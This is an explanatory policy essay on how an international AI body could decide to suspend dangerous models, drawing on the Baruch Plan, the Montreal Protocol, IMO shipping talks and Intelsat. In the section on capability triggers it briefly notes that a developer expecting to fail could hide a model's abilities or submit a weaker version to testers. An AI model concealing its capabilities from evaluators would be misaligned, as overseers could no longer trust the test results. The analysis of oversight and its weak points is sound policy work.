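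Experts who serve in a personal capacity don't speak for their governments, but they may still need legal protection. In 1995, Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was the UN's expert on the independence of judges, gave a magazine interview about lawsuits in Malaysia. Companies and others sued him in Malaysian courts for a total of about $112 million. In 1999, the International Court of Justice advised that he was immune from the lawsuits because he had been speaking as a UN expert. An expert who criticised an AI company's safety tests could face similar claims, so the states that host frontier developers would have to grant this immunity before the first report appeared. Members of the UN's AI panel would also be more secure if they served a longer term without reappointment.

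The right to publish gave ElBaradei and the WHO of 2003 much of their influence. With the same right, an AI body's staff could release their conclusions without asking its members or the company concerned. They would still have to protect some information, just as the IAEA's statute forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets. A company could have a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to ask the body to remove technical details from a report, but not conclusions. Officials should also be free to report that a company or government had refused them access. In January 2020, the WHO's staff knew that China was withholding information about the virus, but the public learned of their frustration only five months later, from leaked recordings.

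## Can a vote bind a powerful state against its will?

Once an AI body's experts have judged a system dangerous, the member states must decide how to respond, and the state whose company built the system will often disagree with the rest. A vote can bind that state only if it has agreed beforehand to accept votes it loses. Powerful states seldom agree to this when their security is at stake. In 1946, the United States proposed that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking a treaty on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. Powerful states did agree to be bound by votes they might lose under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, but its requirements largely suited them anyway.

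### How each rule settles a clash

Suppose an international AI body has 100 members. A company in state A has built a model that the body's experts consider dangerous, and the members must decide whether to suspend its release. Ninety want to suspend it, while A and nine allies oppose the suspension.

| Rule | What a suspension needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member objects | A blocks it |
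| Veto | Two thirds of the votes, and no permanent member against | A blocks it if it is a permanent member |
| Two-thirds majority | 67 votes | Suspended |
| Weighted votes | 85% of the votes, when A holds 16% | A blocks it |
| Double majority | A majority of states with frontier developers, and a majority of the others | Depends on who is in A's group |
| Automatic trigger | A test result above an agreed level | Suspended until members vote to lift it |

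Under consensus, every member has the same formal right to object. But a small state that depends on the others for aid or trade will often keep quiet, while a powerful state can risk objecting alone.

Weighted voting can give a state an unwritten veto. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block any of them. Members can base the weights on population, contributions or, as in the satellite organisation Intelsat, investment. If an AI body based them on compute, the states with the most to lose from restraint would have the most votes.

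If members can't agree, the other rules leave the model on the market, but an automatic trigger leaves it suspended until A persuades the others to lift the suspension.

### The Security Council's veto

The UN Security Council is the usual example of a body that can't act against its strongest members. Most of its decisions need nine votes out of 15, and any of the five permanent members can block them by voting against. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, 11 members voted for a resolution condemning the invasion and three abstained, but it failed because Russia voted against it. The UN Charter requires a state to abstain in a dispute it is party to, but only when the Council is considering a peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can still block sanctions against itself.

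The veto is also very hard to remove, because all five permanent members must ratify any change to the Charter. Procedural questions are exempt from the veto, but in 1945 the great powers claimed a veto over whether a question was procedural. A permanent member could therefore block a decision twice, first when the Council classified it and again when the Council voted on it.

The UN's founders accepted the veto because they wanted the great powers to join, and because a vote to use force against one of them could have started a world war. The second reason is weaker for AI, since suspending a model is a much smaller step than going to war. But the first reason applies as strongly as ever, because an AI body without the United States or China would leave out much of the danger it was meant to control.

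Governments disagree about whether the Council should deal with AI. At the Council's debate in September 2025, Russia argued that work there would duplicate efforts elsewhere, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. In December 2025, France, Slovenia, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security, but they took no position in it on how to govern AI, the Stimson Center notes.

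### A plan to own the atom

The most serious attempt to take away the veto over a dangerous technology began within a year of the UN's founding. In January 1946, the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 states to find ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The US government, the only one with atomic bombs, asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to work out a policy. The committee turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was the best known of them.

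*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946. The consultants who wrote the report thought inspection alone would not be enough. Uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to work out what its government meant to do. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself. States could still run power stations and do peaceful research under licence. If inspectors found a secret national uranium plant, they wouldn't need to prove its purpose, because its existence would break the rules.

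The Authority would spread its plants across several countries in a "strategic balance". If the system collapsed and one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have plants of their own. The United States would hand over its materials, facilities and bombs in stages. (The plan also relied on "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon, which turned out to be technically impossible.)

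*International Control*, from the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, says the report deliberately left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

### Baruch and Gromyko

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the report, and he changed it in several ways. Private industry would keep mining and refining uranium, and a survey of Soviet resources would come first. Any state that broke the treaty would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

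Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two UN committees would exchange scientific information and supervise the agreement, but both would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

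The two governments also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to surveyors while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, thought this was unfair. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, America's ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits, and that it would have to give up both at once. The order Gromyko proposed favoured the Soviet Union just as heavily, because the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before it could be confident that the Soviet Union wasn't building any.

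Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to give up its formal veto, but Zaidi and Dafoe call the American timetable a hidden veto for the United States. The United States would give up little in the early stages, so it could learn what it wanted about the Soviet programme and then stop.

### Ten votes to none

On 5 December 1946, Baruch put his main points to the commission and pressed for a decision. When most of the 12 members opposed an immediate vote, he made what Time's *The Inflexibles* called his first concession after months of inflexible diplomacy. Other delegations tried to find wording that would remove the veto without using the word "veto".

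On 30 December, the commission adopted a report that included Baruch's ban on vetoing punishment (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, New York Herald Tribune). The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Polish delegate explained that the five great powers had not agreed on parts of the report, but he didn't want to reject the "great work" behind the rest.

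Gromyko's speech that day showed that the disagreement over voting had narrowed since June. He accepted, at least in public, that inspectors should work under their own rules and decide by majority in appropriate cases, so the Soviet Union could be outvoted on routine inspections. But he objected to losing the veto over sanctions. He said that losing it would break the UN Charter, and it would also have let other countries vote to punish the Soviet Union.

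The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had a veto but didn't need to use it. In March 1947, the Council sent the problem back to the commission, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. A commission could vote ten to none to recommend abolishing the veto, but only the states that had the veto could give it up.

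### Why historians think it failed

One explanation is that Stalin would never have accepted any plan that kept him from having the bomb. He had started a crash programme to build it in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from his personal archive, which show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely. In October 1946, a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position was weak because Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks, Molotov proposed permanent international inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin approved. The offer kept the veto and answered a public criticism that was hurting the Soviet side, which suggests it was not a real change of mind. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

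Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either, and historians have found considerable reluctance in Washington. Many American officials thought the bomb made up for their shrinking army in Europe, and some called it "the winning weapon". They also expected to be the only country with atomic weapons for years, so an arms race didn't worry them much. In the race models' terms, both governments valued leading highly and gave little weight to the losses from a race.

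Other accounts put more blame on how Washington handled the talks. Wu lists its excessive reliance on a technical plan and its inattention to what the Soviet Union needed. Baruch may have made things worse, because he had little room to compromise on the veto after telling the American public so often that the issue was essential.

Several of his critics thought the veto didn't matter. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation at the UN would collapse and votes would no longer matter. Wallace similarly argued that the other signatories would then be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war.

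Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved it. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as two powers of roughly equal strength or leaders far more worried about an arms race. This seems right to me, though historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

The critics of the veto debate were probably right about 1946, when the only effective punishment for a great power was war. Punishments for breaking an AI treaty could be milder. For example, the treaty could allow each member to stop selling chips to a violator without a central vote that could be vetoed. But a state might refuse to sign a treaty that let its rivals punish it on their own judgement.

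The Soviet Union also had a reasonable objection to majority rule. The United States could count on most of the votes at the UN in 1946, as the result on 30 December showed. One of Gromyko's scientific advisers thought any international control body would in reality be American. China could raise the same objection to an AI body in which most members were American allies.

A powerful state may be harder to bind on AI than on nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a state has enough to survive an attack and strike back, whereas nobody can see a similar limit for AI. A government that agrees to be bound by a vote on AI could therefore give up an advantage that keeps growing.

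### How the ozone treaty binds its members

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under Article 2(9), the members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical in five steps:

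1. Expert panels assess the evidence, at least every four years.
2. The secretariat sends proposed changes to members at least six months before a meeting.
3. Members try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they vote. A change needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.
5. The decision binds every member, normally six months after members receive formal notice of it.

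In the last step, a state that voted against the change has to follow it, and its parliament doesn't have to ratify anything.

In a hypothetical vote among 190 states, 145 are developing and 45 are developed. A proposal wins 130 votes, 110 from developing states and 20 from developed ones.

| Test | Votes needed | Votes in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all votes | 127 of 190 | 130 | Met |
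| Majority of developing countries | 73 of 145 | 110 | Met |
| Majority of developed countries | 23 of 45 | 20 | Not met |

The proposal fails, although more than two thirds of the states vote for it. If three more developed countries and three fewer developing ones voted for it, it would pass with the same total and bind the 22 developed countries that voted against it, even if the United States was one of them. The double majority protects each group from the other, but it doesn't give any single state a veto.

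Under the original 1987 rule, the two thirds had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the rich countries that used most of them. Members replaced this test with the double majority at a meeting in London in 1990 (UN Environment Programme, *The London Amendment*). If an AI body used the older test but measured compute instead of consumption, the United States would probably have a veto, since by most estimates it has more than half of the world's AI compute.

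Members have used the rule to tighten the treaty's limits. In 1987, they agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later used Article 2(9) to lower the developed countries' limit to zero from 1996, apart from essential uses. They also made smaller changes, such as lowering one figure from 3.1% to 2.8% in 1995 in the formula for limiting hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which were replacing CFCs, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

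But members have made all these changes by consensus, without needing to vote. The possibility of being outvoted may have persuaded reluctant states to compromise. Still, we can't learn from the protocol's record whether a powerful state would obey after losing a vote on something that mattered to it.

Article 2(9) also applies only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the states that accept it. Any state may leave the treaty with a year's notice once it has been bound for four years. Governments have therefore agreed to be outvoted on how quickly to phase out a listed chemical, but not on which chemicals to control.

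### What else made it work

The treaty's other terms made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, though they could make an exception for a non-member that followed the rules anyway. A member that refused to accept limits on a particular chemical faced the same ban on trade in that chemical. Barrett thought a treaty needs this kind of pressure to take part.

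Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. In 1990, members decided to set up a Multilateral Fund, funded by richer members, to cover these countries' agreed extra costs. The treaty says their ability to comply will depend on this help.

Substitutes for CFCs were within reach, and DuPont, the American company that made the most CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. Acting alone would still have brought benefits of roughly $1.4 trillion. The United States was in a harmony game, because it gained from limiting CFCs whatever other countries did.

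Frontier AI has few of these advantages. No substitute offers the same economic and military benefits without the danger. Chemists can measure how much CFC a factory produces, while experts still argue about what a given AI model can do. Neither the US nor the Chinese government currently thinks it would benefit from slowing down alone.

An AI agreement could use some of the treaty's tools. Countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them to states that stay outside the agreement, and a fund could give poorer members access to compute. A scientific panel could review limits every few months instead of every four years.

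The double majority is harder to copy because so few states have frontier developers. If one group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If it contained five states, three could outvote those two, but the United States and China would probably refuse to let, say, Britain, France and South Korea decide for them. The rule works for ozone partly because the richer group has dozens of members, so no state in it is an obvious target.

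### A single laboratory for advanced AI

The AI proposal closest to the Acheson-Lilienthal report is the *Multinational AGI Consortium* (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis published in 2023. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work.) MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban anyone else from doing so. Companies could still build AI systems limited to particular tasks. The members would share the benefits of what MAGIC produced.

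Giving MAGIC the sole right to carry out very large training runs would have the same attraction as owning the uranium. Inspectors who found such a run elsewhere wouldn't have to judge whether its purpose was dangerous, and members wouldn't have to vote on each new company model.

Member states would still have to decide which systems MAGIC should build, how much risk to accept and when to release the systems. They could use any of the voting rules in the first table, with the same drawbacks. The proposal does not address, by design, whether states would agree to the ban or what rules they would need to enforce it, so it presents a goal more than a way to reach it. The United States would also be asked to close its leading projects before knowing whether the joint one worked, much as Gromyko asked it to destroy its bombs first.

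The 1946 plan partly guarded against seizure by spreading atomic plants across countries. A government that seized one plant would not gain the use of the others, so some balance would remain. Spreading out MAGIC's data centres would not give the same protection, because a trained AI model is a set of files. A government that seized one data centre might be able to copy MAGIC's best model, and keeping copies in more data centres would only create more places to steal it from.

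### Deciding in advance

Other designs would have states agree on a threshold before anyone reaches it. Under the Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026, the only consequence of reaching it would be a meeting of states. A 2025 paper by Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposes a stronger *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Developers who used more than a set amount of compute would face audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause their work if it found the risk unacceptable. Later that year, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training in 2022 at about 20 times that limit.

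Governments may find it easier to agree on a rule in advance because none of them yet knows whose company it will apply to first. A government that fears its rival will cross the threshold has a reason to want a strict response. This advantage shrinks as one country pulls ahead and sees that the rule would mainly restrain its own companies.

The Security Council tried an automatic trigger when it lifted sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Any participant in the agreement could report that Iran had seriously broken its promises, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, and Russia could not use its own veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes,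 and the sanctions returned in late September.

The trigger got round the veto, but Russia and China said the three governments had not been entitled to use it and refused to recognise the sanctions. In 2020, 13 of the Council's 15 members had rejected an earlier American attempt on the grounds that the United States had already left the agreement. Iran, the target, is also not a permanent member of the Council. A similar mechanism for AI would require the United States and China to agree in advance that it could be used against them.

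A numerical trigger can be clear and still achieve nothing if the response depends on another vote. Under EU rules, a member's budget deficit should not exceed 3% of its national income. France and Germany both broke the limit, and in November 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, recommended tougher action against them. Nobody disputed the figures, but the next step needed a vote by finance ministers, who suspended the procedure instead.

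In 2011, the EU reversed part of the rule, so that some penalties would take effect unless a large majority of governments voted against them. When Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the Commission recommended setting the fines at zero, so ministers didn't have to vote against a fine to spare either country.

The numbers can also be wrong. In 2009, Greece's official estimate of that year's budget deficit rose from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP after a change of government. Deficits are much easier to measure than an AI system's abilities, and accountants had been measuring them for decades.

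### What should the trigger measure?

Compute is the simplest thing to measure, because it depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long, but it's only a rough guide to danger. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years, a training run just under a fixed limit would produce a model as capable as one that had once needed eight times as much compute. The body would have to keep lowering the limit, and a state that could veto each reduction would be able to train increasingly capable models without breaking the rule.

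A trigger based on capability measures the danger more directly but leaves more to argue about. Suppose states agree to suspend any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts to break into a well-defended network. A model with a true success rate of 45% should pass, and one with a rate of 55% should be suspended. The table shows how often a test would misclassify each model if every attempt is independent.

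| Attempts in the test | Model at 45% wrongly suspended | Model at 55% wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 25% |
| 200 | 9% | 7% |

With 20 attempts, the test clears the more dangerous model a quarter of the time. A government that wanted to protect its company could insist on a short test and demand a retest after a bad result. If the company may take the 20-attempt test three times and needs to pass only once, the chance of clearing the model at 55% rises from 25% to about 58%. The treaty would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the rules for repeating a test before anyone knew the result.

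The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. A global body could similarly keep a model suspended while its government challenged the test. Independent experts should decide the challenge, because powerful states would regain their veto if the member states decided it.

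This arrangement would move much of the conflict from the vote to the test, which is an improvement as long as the evidence is clear and the testers are independent. It would help least with borderline models. A developer that expected to fail would also have a strong reason to hide its model's abilities or give the testers a weaker version.

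## How do commercial interests enter an international body?

Companies have no vote in most international bodies, but governments often vote with companies' interests in mind. In October 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, postponed a decision on charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions after the United States threatened countries that supported the charge. Its members were still arguing about it in December 2026. Much of the shipping industry wanted a global rule, so industry opposition alone doesn't explain the delay.

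### National champions and borrowed expertise

A national champion is a company whose success its government treats as a national interest. When the EU was negotiating its AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's champion was Mistral and Germany's was Aleph Alpha, young companies that the two governments hoped would compete with American developers. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. The final law did include binding rules, but two large member states had presented the companies' arguments as their own positions in the negotiations.

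The American and Chinese governments have far more at stake. In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital projects, mostly data centres and their chips. That is roughly 800 times the IAEA's regular yearly budget. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China had 15%. Seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An American president who agreed to pause AI training could expect share prices and pension savings to fall long before anyone noticed a benefit.

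Regulators also depend on companies for knowledge. The American aviation authority let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and the authority's staff didn't fully understand a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Other countries had let the plane fly largely because the American authority had certified it. An AI body could repeat the mistake if it relied on a national institute's tests and the institute relied on the developer.

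A government can use trade to protect its companies abroad. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. Trump also withdrew the United States from a 2021 agreement on a 15% minimum corporate tax. A former official of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, writes in IPS Journal that this left the technology giants to grow richer and more powerful.

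### A seat for shipping companies

The IMO has 176 member states, and each chooses its own delegation, which can include company staff. Trade associations can also attend as observers. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, found in 2017 that 31% of the states at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. That figure is old, and some of those representatives may only have given technical advice. Outsiders can't easily tell, because many of the talks are private. Campaigners quoted in Il Nautilus' *With Uncertainty Shrouding UN Shipping Climate Talks, NGOs Call on Governments* (2026) said a working group on emissions met mostly in private in November 2026.

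Shipping companies have unusual influence over some governments because a shipowner can register a ship in almost any country, and countries such as Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands earn income from registration fees. A private company based in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' register, and its staff have often represented the country at the IMO. The New York Times later reported that when the islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, came to London in 2015 to argue for emissions cuts, he had to contest the country's seat with the company. The Marshall Islands later became one of the strongest supporters of a charge on emissions, so a government can regain control of its seat if it wants to.

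Fleet size also largely determines what each member pays the IMO. Transparency International found in 2018 that five flag states paid more than 43% of members' contributions.

An AI body would be open to similar influence. Few governments employ people who can judge a frontier model, and a small state might accept an expert whose salary a developer pays. The body could at least require every delegation to disclose who employs its members.

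### The vote on shipping emissions

In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved the draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Each ship would have a strict and a looser target for the emissions from its fuel. The charge would be $100 for each tonne between the two targets and $380 for each tonne beyond the looser one. A ship that missed the strict target by 3,000 tonnes and the looser one by 1,000 would be charged $580,000. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

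The committee planned to adopt the framework formally in October, which required a two-thirds majority. On 10 October, a week before the vote, three members of Trump's cabinet issued a joint statement calling it a global carbon tax that could raise shipping costs by 10% or more. They said the United States was considering several measures against countries that supported it:

- barring their ships from American ports, or charging them extra fees
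- restricting visas for ships' crews
- imposing penalties linked to US government contracts
- imposing sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven" climate policies

The port measures were especially threatening to flag states. If the United States penalised ships flying a particular flag, their owners could register them elsewhere and the flag state would lose the registration fees.

On 17 October, Saudi Arabia won a vote to adjourn the meeting for a year. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports a result of 57 to 49 and a walkout by Pacific island delegations in protest. Another 21 states abstained. If four of the 57 had voted the other way, the result would have been a tie. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), the United States called the adjournment a "win".

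It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed, because more states took part than in April and some governments had their own worries about costs and the supply of clean fuel. But opponents needed only a simple majority to delay a measure that needed two thirds to pass. The United States got the result it wanted without carrying out its threats.

### What happened in 2026

When the committee met again in the spring, 55 countries spoke in support of the framework and its carbon price, while 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. The IMO planned to resume the adoption session on 4 December, but the committee dropped the session that week without a vote.

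The committee instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would split later, but leaves open the date of the split and the level of the targets. Companies could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, so they might profit from missing their targets. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would probably be the last to benefit. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned.

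IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, saying that members wanted a compromise and that a divisive vote could make it harder to write the guidelines and set up the checks that the rules would need (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, since the IMO relies on governments to enforce its rules on ships. But if members always wait for broad agreement, a minority gains much of the power of a veto, although the IMO's rules don't give it one.

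Carbon Brief counts the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states among the framework's supporters. According to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), an observer from a German environmental group listed the United States, Saudi Arabia, Argentina, Panama and Liberia as opponents.

*IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reports that, before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework. German shipowners supported the rules because the EU and Britain already have similar ones, which put European companies at a disadvantage. Several large Greek shipowners had opposed the framework, but the main opposition came from governments with large oil and gas industries to protect.

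In AI, too, the decisive commercial opposition might come from companies that a rule doesn't directly cover. If developers accepted a limit on training runs, the companies that sell them chips and data-centre space could still ask their governments to block it. The threat of retaliation could also be stronger than in shipping, because many countries depend on American chips and cloud services. A government that voted to suspend an American model might fear losing access to both.

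### Votes for investors

Intelsat, the satellite consortium, gave companies a formal role. Eleven governments founded it in August 1964 to build and own a global communications system. The treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), allowed each government to name a public or private organisation to invest and vote on its behalf. The United States chose COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of COMSAT's shares, and the US president appointed only three of its 15 directors. COMSAT also managed the satellite system.

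Each investor's votes matched its share of the investment. The treaty listed 19 prospective members:

| Investors | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| 15 European states | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% |

Important decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest investor held, or 73.5% at the start. The United States had a veto, because no group could reach that total without it. But it also needed some European votes, because the support of Canada, Australia and Japan wasn't enough. On certain matters, such as contracts and launches, the extra 12.5 points fell to 8.5 if members were deadlocked after 60 days. Those three countries held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could only delay these decisions. The American share would fall as more countries joined, but a limit on newcomers' shares kept it above half.

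Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) considers the early Intelsat a success. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Members made most decisions unanimously.

A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%, however much the country used the system, and COMSAT gradually lost its role as manager. The agreement also set up an assembly in which each state had one vote (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981). The United States had expected to lose influence and had accepted this in return for a quick start and control over the early choices, such as what kind of satellite to build.

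By 1999, Intelsat had 143 members, and American companies were running rival satellites. In *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), the Senate Commerce Committee complained that Intelsat had unfair privileges as an intergovernmental competitor, and noted that the United States could "influence, but not control" it. The committee's bill barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it became a private company. If Intelsat didn't meet the bill's conditions, the United States would have to leave. Congress passed a version of the bill in 2000, and Intelsat was privatised the next year. Competition from fibre-optic cables was already pushing it to privatise. Still, the cap on American votes hadn't limited the power the United States had through control of access to its market.

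### Would shared profits make members more careful?

Forethought, a research organisation, proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to develop AGI. It argued that the United States might share control in return for money, talent and secure supplies of chips, while its allies would gain access to the technology and some say over it. Forethought didn't claim that such a project would be desirable, only that Intelsat shows one could work. It acknowledged that AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did. It put the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion.

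Forethought's follow-up note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), describes a project in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. It could therefore decide most questions alone, because they would need only a simple majority. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold 15% of the shares. Releasing a model would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Every founder would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

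Sharing profits could reduce the danger of a race between members, as Roussel and colleagues' model suggests. But it also gives every member a reason to want profits sooner.

Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a year of safety tests would earn the project an extra $200 billion and add a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and that one founding government values its own loss in a catastrophe at $40 trillion. Its expected loss from skipping the tests is then $4 billion. It would insist on the tests if it had no share in the profits, but with a share above 2% it would gain more than $4 billion by skipping them. The eight smaller founders would hold just under 2% each on average, so the typical one would still narrowly prefer the tests. The United States would gain $104 billion by skipping them, so it would want the tests only if it valued its own loss at more than 26 times $40 trillion.

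The rule for releases would help here, because any four founders could block one. But their resistance would weaken as profits grew, and countries outside the project would bear much of the risk. The note also reserves some shares for non-members that stop training frontier models. This would spread the benefits more fairly, but it would also give more governments a financial reason to favour an early release.

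The project would probably speed up AI development at first. The note suggests training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to put the project clearly ahead of its competitors. It treats earlier AGI as acceptable if the developers gain more control over the pace, including the ability to stop. That trade makes sense only if members would use this ability. Intelsat's history doesn't show whether they would, because its members all wanted the technology they shared as soon as possible and never had to consider holding it back.

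A project could avoid part of this problem by giving members fixed payments or guaranteed access to compute, so that an early release wouldn't earn them more. It could also leave safety decisions to people with no financial stake in the project.

### What AI companies ask for

Several leading AI companies say they want international rules. On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026). He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and judging safeguards, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also wanted fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about new threats.

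Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, called for global standards for testing models and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents. He suggested governments start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to verify one another's commitments. These proposals go further than the American government's position, but none would give an international body the power to stop a training run.

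Other technology companies disagree. The heads of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI, and Meta want to press ahead at full speed, The Brussels Times reported in November. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if training slowed, and a pause could keep Meta behind the leading developers. But those who want a slowdown have commercial interests too, so these motives alone don't show which side is right.

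Critics accuse the companies that support regulation of seeking protection from competitors. In June 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Amodei believed AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. A few months later, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a strategy of "regulatory capture", which means shaping rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

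The charge is plausible because complying with a rule often costs large and small companies about the same. If safety reviews cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.25% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Strict rules could also prevent developers from releasing models that anyone can download, which would remove a source of cheap competition. The charge is less plausible for a rule that applies only above a very high level of compute, because such a rule would mainly restrict the companies asking for it.

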